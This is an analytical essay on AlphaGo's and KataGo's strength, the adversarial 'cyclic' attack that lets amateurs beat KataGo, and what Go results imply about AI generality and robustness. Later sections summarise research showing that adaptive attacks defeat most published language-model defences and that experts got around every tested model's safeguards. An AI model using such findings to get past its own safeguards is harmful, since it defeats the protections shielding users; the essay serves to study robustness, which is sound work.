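The 4–1 score alone does not prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee. If the two had been equal, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. A score of 12–3, the same proportion over fifteen games, would have ruled out equality at the usual 95% level.

Wang and colleagues convert AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee into a lead of 240 Elo points, as one step in estimating another engine's strength. They advise caution about the result. The interval is wide, running from AlphaGo being about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 920 points stronger.

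AlphaGo lost only one of its 74 official games. Treating these games as a single series would put the human chance of winning a game between 0.03% and 7.3%. But later, stronger versions played 64 of them, so those games are little evidence of how beatable the version Lee faced was.

Irpan (2016), blogging about the match, wrote after two games that it was hard to imagine Lee adapting enough to win the next three. He was right, although AlphaGo's two wins out of two were compatible with a true win rate as low as 16%. After game 4, Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), summarising a report in Wired, presented Lee's win as a sign that AI "had not completely outstripped human competitors". That is a fair conclusion from one win, since it means only that the best human still had some chance.

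Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wrote most of the commentary in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) after game 2. Professionals had thought the early games looked balanced, but he suspected that Lee was far outclassed and that people could not see it because AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, AlphaGo could have won even after giving Lee a one-stone handicap.

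After game 4 he added that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated this reading. The games might have looked balanced because of a quirk of the Monte Carlo method, rather than because AlphaGo played too well for people to follow. He still did not think AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Lee, and thought it was probably "superhuman with bugs". He called the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman, but flawed enough that a human can understand it, exploit it and sometimes defeat it, the "Kasparov Window", and said it might be wider than he had thought. He left open whether game 4 had exposed a fundamental flaw or a surface bug.

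A simpler explanation is that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee and did not malfunction. A much stronger player with bugs can also win 4–1, but it loses suddenly from a good position, as AlphaGo did in game 4, whereas a slightly stronger player usually loses by giving away a little more than the opponent over many moves.

David Silver's estimate that AlphaGo had a delusion in about one game in five also favours Yudkowsky's explanation. If AlphaGo lost every game in which it had a delusion, and won 98% of its other games against Lee, it would win about 78% overall, close to the actual score. In game 5, though, AlphaGo recovered from an early mistake, so not every serious error lost it the game. According to Google's account, commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning that game until the end. It is hard to judge from this whether the players were close in strength, because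 AlphaGo was not designed to maximise its margin of victory.

### Shin's win with a handicap

Shin's match doesn't fit the argument, because a superhuman player can lose if it gives its opponent a large enough head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match, Shin called beating an engine on even terms "currently impossible".

The match is evidence that KataGo is superhuman in the usual sense. KataGo outscored Shin, the world's best player, in all three games, though Shin gave up some points on purpose to keep his positions safe.

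Shin's wins challenge the belief that humans might need as many as six handicap stones, but how often he could repeat them is unknown. If he had an even chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three half the time. He would have to keep winning two games in three for about 40 games before the confidence interval ruled out an even chance.

Shin ranked his result below Lee's. "I don't think this compares," he said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Lee's win is unmatched as an achievement on even terms, but KataGo is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Neither result could have been inferred from the other. Lee's win shows that the best human could beat that year's engine in an even game, and Shin's wins show that the best human ten years later could hold a two-stone lead against a stronger engine.

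Yangcheng Evening News describes another disadvantage for humans. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human opponent is almost certain that the engine has a good continuation ready. That belief affects the human's nerves and choice of strategy, so strong players tend to avoid fights with engines altogether.

Yudkowsky had stated this deference as a rule. If a person thinks move X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, the person should conclude that X is worse than it looked or Y is better, not that AlphaGo has made a mistake. He wrote after game 4 that the rule still held for chess engines. For Go engines, it fails when KataGo leaves an endangered ring undefended, because a person who thinks this is a mistake is right. Pelrine won his games by trusting his own judgment at that point.

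### Pelrine's wins and the word "superhuman"

Pelrine's record is much stronger statistical evidence than Lee's or Shin's. If each game against JBXKata005 had been a coin toss, he would have won at least 14 of 15 only about once in 2,000 attempts. He also played without a handicap. So if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the engine reliably, this version of KataGo was not superhuman.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* drew this conclusion from the attack. The post first described Go as "unsolved", and readers objected because "solved" has an exact meaning in game theory. A game is solved when someone has proved how it ends under perfect play, and nobody has done this for full-size Go, however strong the engines are. The author had meant "solved" loosely, as AI researchers do when they call chess solved, and changed the title to its present wording.

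One critic still found the framing misleading, because people had not become better than KataGo at Go. They had carried out a strategy that a training program had found using a great deal of computation. The author replied that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and compared the strategy to engine preparation in chess. Someone who beats Magnus Carlsen, then the world's strongest player, with a prepared refutation has beaten Carlsen, whether the refutation came from an engine, a friend or an opening book.

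The critic answered with a harder case, in which someone queries a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find his weakness. It would then be doubtful whether that person had beaten Carlsen at all. This is closer to what happened to KataGo, since the adversary could consult KataGo's network freely.

The author conceded that if the simulation showed Carlsen would have a stroke after two particular opening moves, playing those moves would not count as beating him at chess. But a person cannot memorise millions of positions, so the program has to give them something short enough to remember and general enough to use in new games. Players call this a strategy, whether they learned it from a coach or a computer. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

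The stronger argument is that Pelrine himself won, because he played without help and the engine could have stopped him with ordinary moves. But his win does not show that he or anyone else plays better Go than KataGo in general.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by separating capability (average-case performance) from robustness (worst-case performance). They call KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper because its capability is far above any human's, and they use the cyclic attack to show that its robustness is not superhuman. On this account, the forum post and the paper agree about how KataGo performs and differ only over whether to call it superhuman.

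Whether to call a Go engine superhuman still matters, because either choice can mislead. Readers may wrongly assume that no amateur could beat KataGo if they hear that it is superhuman, or that professionals can compete with engines in ordinary games if they hear that no engine is.

A lack of known losses can't settle whether an engine meets either side's standard. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before they found it in 2022. Until then, KataGo would have seemed to meet the standard that no human could beat it reliably.

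### Why one rating cannot describe these players

The same distinction causes trouble for Elo ratings. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Solving the Elo formula for the difference in rating gives

400 · log10(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620

so the adversary should be about 620 points stronger. By the estimate of Wang and colleagues, KataGo is already some 650 points above the best human with just 512 visits. The best human would therefore beat the adversary only about once in 1,500 games. Yet the novice Tony Wang beat it twice, and its games against the public put it at beginner level. A rating that reflected those games would predict that it loses essentially every game against KataGo.

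No other choice of numbers would help. Write A, K and N for the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and the novice. Whatever the ratings are, going round the circle must bring the total back to zero:

(A − K) + (K − N) + (N − A) = 0

The results imply that A − K is about 620, K − N is more than 650 because the novice is far weaker than the best human, and N − A is above zero because the novice beat the adversary. The three differences therefore add up to more than 1,270, when they should add up to zero.

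A rating program would still produce numbers, but they would depend on how often each pair of players met. If the program included a thousand games between the adversary and KataGo, KataGo's rating would fall sharply even though it played as well as before against everyone else. An Elo rating summarizes ordinary play well, but it is misleading as a prediction of results against an opponent trying to exploit the engine.

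### Does KataGo lack a concept that amateurs have?

Some people also conclude from the blunders that engines do not really understand Go. Tseng and colleagues make a limited version of this claim in their conference paper, writing that the best Go agents "fail to represent a feature", the ring, that amateurs easily learn. The forum poster had expected AlphaGo and its successors to have a solid grasp of liberties and of living and dead groups, because these are among the game's few basic ideas. The cyclic attack convinced the poster that the programs had learned only something similar that works in most positions.

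Only the attacks on KataGo and similar engines support this claim. Shin's games contain no known blunder that an amateur would have avoided. AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 came in a fight so complicated that a professional might also have gone wrong. AlphaGo's moves after move 87 were poor by any standard, but by then it had lost its lead.

KataGo may be missing a very specific idea about rings. If its network counts a ring's liberties more than once, as Wu believes, it has learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere but fails in one kind of position. Commenters under the forum post disagreed about how much this matters. One saw it as serious evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Liberties are clearly defined in a game with simple rules, so they should be natural in this sense if any concept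 is.

Others thought the attack itself supported the hypothesis. The adversary learned it without human examples, yet people could describe it using ideas they already had, such as surrounded groups and races to capture, and could then use it themselves. The adversary could have won instead through a series of slightly odd moves in which nobody could find a plan.

Experiments on KataGo's network suggest that "fail to represent" is too strong. A few of its channels changed sharply when Wang and colleagues broke a ring, so the network does react to whether a ring is closed, but it still evaluates the position wrongly. The reaction could be a side effect of counting liberties twice, in which case the network would have no separate representation of a ring. Nobody has traced the calculation well enough to tell. In the forum discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network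 said one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far.

The claim also depends on which part of the engine it describes. KataGo's program applies the rules of capture exactly, as it must to play legal Go. With enough visits, the search can sometimes play out the capture of a ring and find in time that the ring is lost. The error is in the network, which guides which moves the search explores and evaluates the positions it reaches.

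KataGo's networks learned to defend the rings they had trained on, then lost to slightly different ones. This is the best evidence that KataGo lacks the general concept, because we would expect the same result from a player who had learned many separate cases but not the rule that connects them.

KataGo evaluates ordinary positions better than any professional, and it evaluates surrounded groups correctly when their stones do not form a loop. An amateur understands one basic idea better than KataGo does, but understands nearly everything built on that idea much less well. KataGo's losses to humans therefore do not show that it fails to understand Go in general.

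### Human blind spots

One reply is that people also have blind spots. Most professionals would not have considered AlphaGo's move 37, and KataGo's unusual second move against Shin made a month of his preparation useless. Yudkowsky wrote that most of AlphaGo's "stupid" moves seemed to be too clever for people to understand, while a few seemed to be truly stupid. Each of the clever moves showed that people had misjudged the position.

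These human errors are much less serious than KataGo's. The second move surprised Shin, but he lost his lead only much later. In the cyclic attack, a player who otherwise plays like a beginner captures a huge group and wins. No known method lets a beginner do this to a professional.

Nobody has searched for weaknesses in human professionals the way researchers searched for them in KataGo. That search took about a million training games between an adversary program and a frozen copy of KataGo. No professional could play a million games without learning from them, and no program imitates a professional well enough to take their place. Professionals may therefore have weaknesses that only such a search would find. Many opponents have studied professionals' games and tried to beat them, but this is good evidence only against weaknesses that people can find.

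People usually answer the comparison by saying that humans correct their mistakes. After Shin lost game 1, KataGo began game 2 with the same opening move. Shin replied differently, according to International Business Times, and won. The frozen version of KataGo kept making the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues warn that ranks on the Go server KGS may not be reliable for engines, because people can play the same program many times and adjust their strategy while the program stays the same. They compare this to a mild adversarial attack. An engine's KGS rank may therefore be lower than it would be if every opponent were playing it for the first time.

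Still, a fixed engine repeats its mistakes because its operators have stopped training it, and it would do so however well it understood Go. In a fairer comparison, the engine would also train on its losses, as a human does.

A commenter under the forum post predicted that a network unable to recognise rings in general might learn to treat them as dangerous only in the top left corner. The adversary would then move to the top right, and the network would lose its defence of the first corner while learning to defend the second. This would continue forever, because the network could not avoid rings everywhere and still win at Go.

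The nine rounds of attack and defence partly confirmed this. The engine never developed a general defence, so new rings kept working, but it kept its defences against the old ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its large store of training games, which still held games from all the previous rounds.

Humans have another advantage because someone can tell them how to defend against the attack. The nearest equivalent for an engine is a hand-written routine like the one that reads ladders for KataGo.

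## What results in Go say about AI in general

Some people take AlphaGo's success as a sign that its methods can lead to general intelligence, the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Others take KataGo's defeats as a sign that all AI systems built on neural networks share a limit.

Results in Go support general conclusions about AI only when combined with premises from outside the game. AlphaGo's success is evidence that AI could become highly capable in almost every field if its methods do not depend on special features of Go, and if researchers can put other important problems into a form those methods can handle. To conclude from KataGo's weakness that AI systems in general will still fail against opponents who look for their weaknesses, one must assume that the weakness comes from something KataGo shares with other systems, and that neither greater ability nor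 known defences remove it. The two conclusions are compatible, since a highly capable system could still have weaknesses that an opponent can find.

### DeepMind's case for a general method

Ten years after the match in Seoul, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, March 2026) linked AlphaGo to DeepMind's later work in science and mathematics. AlphaZero took the method from Go to chess and shogi. AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, AlphaProof proved mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve found more efficient computer programs. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis called games the "perfect proving ground" for ideas about algorithms.

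Some of these systems support the argument better than others. AlphaFold 2 earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024, but it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. It does not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Its success shows that neural networks can solve a hard problem in biology, but it provides little evidence about self-play.

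AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaGo. It writes proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. With a separate geometry program, it matched a silver medallist's score, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It needed several days of computation, while the contestants have nine hours.

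AlphaEvolve also depends on automatic checking, because it keeps the programs that score well on a test. So there is good evidence that learning by trial and error, combined with search, works beyond board games when a computer can check the answer.

Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and expects general intelligence to need a broad model of the world and specialised tools as well as AlphaGo's search and planning. He also sets a higher standard for creativity than move 37, saying that a truly inventive system would have to come up with a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for it.

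David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the bolder argument that language models, which learn mostly from human writing, cannot get far beyond what people already know. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more of the same text would not have corrected it. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to act in the world over long periods and learn from the results. Silver has since started a London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build such a system. Huang and Lin, whose firm is backing the laboratory, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training.

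Silver and Sutton concede that systems like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. Language models became general by learning from human data, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. The history since 2016 does not show that AlphaGo's method leads to general intelligence by itself. Silver and Sutton predict that the method will achieve much more once researchers combine it with the breadth of language models. They cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language model improved its reasoning through rewards instead of worked examples. Both examples largely involve problems whose answers a program can check.

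### What Go provides for free

Go has three features that make learning easier, and few practical problems share them. Its rules never change, so a lesson from one game still holds in the next. A program can simulate the game perfectly with very little computation. And every game has a clear winner.

A cheap simulator matters because self-play needs so many games. KataGo's 2022 network had trained on about 57 million games. If each had been a one-hour trial in the real world, running them one after another would have taken about 6,500 years. A company could run many trials at once, but each would cost more than a simulated Go game, and mistakes in a hospital or on a road do more harm than losing a game.

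Perfect simulation also lets an engine look far ahead. The ladder described earlier takes 59 moves, and KataGo can compute the exact board position after each one. A system that had to predict the results of its actions, and was right 99% of the time at each step, would get all 59 steps right only about 55% of the time (0.99^59).

DeepMind has partly removed the need for a perfect simulator. Its MuZero program, described in 2020, learned its own model of how a game develops and used that model, rather than the rules, to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned video games. This showed that the search can work without a perfect simulator. But MuZero still practised in games that ran quickly and exactly, so its results do not show that the training can too.

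In Go, the engine learns to win, which is also what its designers want, apart from disputes over scoring like the one about the passing attack. Outside games, it is harder to find such a clear measure of success, so a measurement often has to stand in for the goal. A health assistant rewarded when its users have a low resting heart rate might learn to recommend drugs that slow the heart.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to set rewards for goals that are harder to define than winning a game. A second network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward that fits what the user asked for, then correct the combination based on how satisfied the user is with the results. This would catch some bad rewards, but a user can be satisfied with advice that does harm years later. They offer the idea as a sketch, and AlphaGo's record cannot show whether it would work,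 because the rules of Go already determine who wins.

### Marcus on built-in knowledge

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats what a mind or machine can do as the product of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A real blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the rules and the layout of the board. They also had it learn from rotated and reflected positions. The programmers, not the program, recognized that this works in Go but not in chess, and they left it out when they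 moved to chess.

Marcus compares AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. He assumes that the Atari system could not have learned to play top-level Go, and infers that AlphaGo's extra structure explains part of its success. The inference is plausible, but he cites no test of the Atari system on Go.

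Sutton is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argued in a 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research that the biggest advances come from great computing power and very little built-in knowledge. He and Marcus disagree partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Marcus includes tree search, which Sutton considers a general method that improves with more computation.

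Results in Go partly support both Sutton and Marcus. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors after training without human games, as Sutton would expect. But KataGo stopped misreading ladders only after programmers gave it a routine for reading them, as Marcus would expect. Convolution, which Marcus credits with making deep learning work, may also have contributed to KataGo's errors with rings, although an engine without convolution made similar errors.

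Marcus also argues that each version of AlphaZero can play only one game. A human player can say whether the board is symmetrical, try to lose on purpose or switch to a smaller board. The board-size example applies less to KataGo, which uses one network for several sizes, though it trained on those sizes. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) adds that people can learn the rules and the idea of looking ahead, while AlphaZero's programmers built both in. MuZero has since learned something equivalent to the rules, but not how to search.

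People did some of the work of adapting the method to each game, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that the method would work on problems nobody has prepared for it. It could still work on other problems.

### Skill, transfer and intelligence

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the idea that each success brings AI a step closer to general intelligence. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Progress on one task may or may not lead towards general ability.

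Mitchell's test is transfer, which means using what was learned in one setting in another. AlphaZero's networks do badly on it. DeepMind used the same training procedure for each game but trained a separate network from random weights each time, so the chess network gained nothing from what the Go network had learned. Similarly, *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) rates AI systems separately on self-learning and generalisation.

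Mitchell also questions DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging domains, because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. Her example, taken from Marcus, is charades, which children can play but which was far beyond any AI system in 2021. General models have since come to handle a much wider range of tasks, but mostly by learning from human data, so their progress does not support the inference from Go that she criticised.

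In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge.

By Chollet's definition, KataGo's playing strength is a poor measure of its intelligence. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games, about one for every 780 that KataGo trained on. The comparison is not quite fair, because KataGo became much stronger than any professional, and people bring a lifetime of other experience to their first game. Chollet's definition is meant to allow for such differences, which also makes intelligence hard to calculate for people.

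Mitchell and Chollet show that we cannot judge from results at Go how far AlphaGo's methods will take AI, and that we would learn more by testing how quickly a system picks up something new. They do not show that the methods are a dead end.

### From KataGo's losses to a limit on AI

The argument from failure gained attention in February 2023, as news spread that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus compared the program's losses with the errors of driverless cars and chatbots. He concluded that "we can never be sure" a deep learning system can extend what it knows to new situations, however good it looks. Stuart Russell, an author of the paper on the attack, told the *Financial Times* that people had been far too hasty in calling machines superhumanly intelligent.

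Marcus is right that good results in familiar situations do not guarantee good results in unfamiliar ones. But one weakness shared by a group of similar Go engines cannot establish the much stronger claim that deep learning in general lacks any conceptual depth.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than human players, while language models at the time were still worse than people at many tasks. Go is also a contest, so a winning engine must already have learned to deal with an opponent trying to beat it. And KataGo uses search to check its moves before playing them. The researchers reasoned that if an attack could beat such a system, many other AI systems would probably be vulnerable too.

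In 2020 Gleave and colleagues beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned physical contests through self-play. Those robots were less capable than people, so they might have lost simply because they were not good enough. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* presents the work on KataGo as an answer to this doubt. It is a good answer because KataGo is superhuman on average, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that superhuman average performance guarantees good worst-case performance.

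It takes more to show that other AI systems have similar weaknesses. The reasoning of Wang and colleagues works only if Go really is a hard case for attackers, and in some ways it is an easy one:

- KataGo learned from self-play, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, and its developers often train it on attacks as well.
- One capture can decide a game of Go, which would not happen in a task where small gains and losses add up.
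- KataGo cannot refuse to play, ask for help or walk away from a strange position, and the attacker has a hundred moves or more to build the trap.

Other features of Go make an engine easier to defend than a language model. An attacker in Go is limited to legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can type anything. The rules of Go also settle whether the engine has lost, but people disagree about which answers a language model should refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend trying the attack on strong systems in other games.

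Evidence from other fields suggests that AI systems outside Go have similar weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a systematic search that found diverse situations in which a leading football-playing program made poor decisions. It also reports many inputs that made language models produce unwanted answers. Image classifiers have had similar problems for more than a decade. But these failures need not share a cause with KataGo's, and knowing why KataGo misjudges rings would not show where to look for a language model's weaknesses.

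Tseng and colleagues predict that if researchers cannot achieve robustness in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. That is a reasonable guess, but experiments on those applications are much better evidence.

### Larger language models and longer reasoning

KataGo resisted the cyclic attack better when it searched more, but larger and stronger networks did not solve the problem. Researchers have studied similar questions in language models, where letting the model reason for longer before it answers roughly corresponds to more search.

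Without training against attacks, larger language models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng, tested many models, mostly on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. With training against attacks, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but more computation. Attackers still gained more than defenders from extra computation in every model studied. The trend suggested that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models, but that is an extrapolation.

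The results for longer reasoning are more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had two of the company's early reasoning models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. The share of successful attacks fell towards zero in many tests, but in some it did not fall, particularly when the rules for what the model should answer were ambiguous.

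In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Tong Wu and colleagues found that smaller, openly available models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers had access to the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust.

Go offers one reason not to expect too much from longer reasoning in language models. KataGo's search can correct its network because it applies the rules exactly. A language model that considers whether to answer a question usually has no such check and relies on the same network that may have misjudged the question.

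KataGo's repairs stopped known attacks but not retrained ones, and defences for language models have a similar problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, examined 12 published defences. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Attacks can nevertheless come to require much more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Timbers and colleagues proposed judging game programs similarly, by how much effort it takes to find a way to beat them.

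An AI system may be poorly protected even if each attack on it is unlikely to succeed. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A Go engine that loses one game in a hundred is excellent, but whether the same failure rate is acceptable in a language model depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

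The findings on language models broadly agree with those on KataGo, but they would support the same conclusions without the Go results.

### Games as tests of general models

AlphaGo and KataGo learned only Go, but researchers now also use games to test general models that were not built to play them. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, where such models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, but any strong chess engine would have beaten every model that took part. The models had no access to chess engines, and some forfeited games because they repeatedly suggested illegal moves.

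The tournament showed which model was better at chess against those opponents, under those conditions. It is weak evidence about the models' general intelligence, because a model may play well after reading a lot about chess. It also reveals little about their worst-case play, because nobody trained an opponent to exploit them. In 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion, which test skills that chess does not.

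In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models judge a chess position by the position itself or by how it is written down. They rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which should not change who is winning. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated 500 pairs of original and rotated positions. Even the best model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other in only 53 pairs (10.6%). The models often declared the rotated position illegal, although it was not.

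This was a harsh test, because boards without pawns are rare in the early and middle parts of a game. The models are also no longer the newest. In four of the other tests, the more accurate models also tended to be more consistent, so average performance gave some indication of consistency. Hu and colleagues note that chess engines are also inconsistent on equivalent positions, and that Stockfish, one of the strongest, is much more consistent when it searches more deeply. The result shows that these models did not represent the board reliably. It does not show how an attacker would exploit this, because nobody chose the positions to deceive a particular model.

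Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did use an adversary. They trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves and nothing else, then checked whether the models always made legal moves. The table shows how often one of them, trained on ten million random games, eventually made an illegal move:

| Opponent | Games with an illegal move by the model |
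|---|---|
| The model itself, with illegal moves corrected | 17% |
| Random legal moves | 67% |
| Legal moves chosen to provoke an error | 97% |

None of the 24 models had fully learned the rules, though the choice of training games made a large difference. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of its games against random opponents. As with KataGo, the results against familiar opponents greatly understated how often an adversary could succeed. But these models were tiny by current standards and could not search or check their moves, so the percentages do not apply to a large general model.

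Balogh and Jelasity could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the networks, but in most of the models this information had no causal role in choosing the next move. Claims about what a network understands therefore need evidence that the network uses the information it contains. The channels in KataGo's network that respond to rings may likewise have no causal role in its choice of moves.

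ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring intelligence as he defines it. It places an AI system in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best general model at the time scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

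Both scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different software around the model. The setup with the higher score uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a long task. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same software. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. As with KataGo and its search, the result reflects the whole system, not just the network.

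Astra's scores are much better evidence of general ability than any result at Go, because they measure how well a system plays games it has not practised. They also show that the most capable AI systems are no longer narrow in the way that Marcus and Mitchell rightly said AlphaZero was. But the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 still have fixed rules, an exact simulator and a definite goal, even if the player has to discover them. The test measures average performance on games that people designed in advance, and nobody has reported a search for the games on which Astra does worst.
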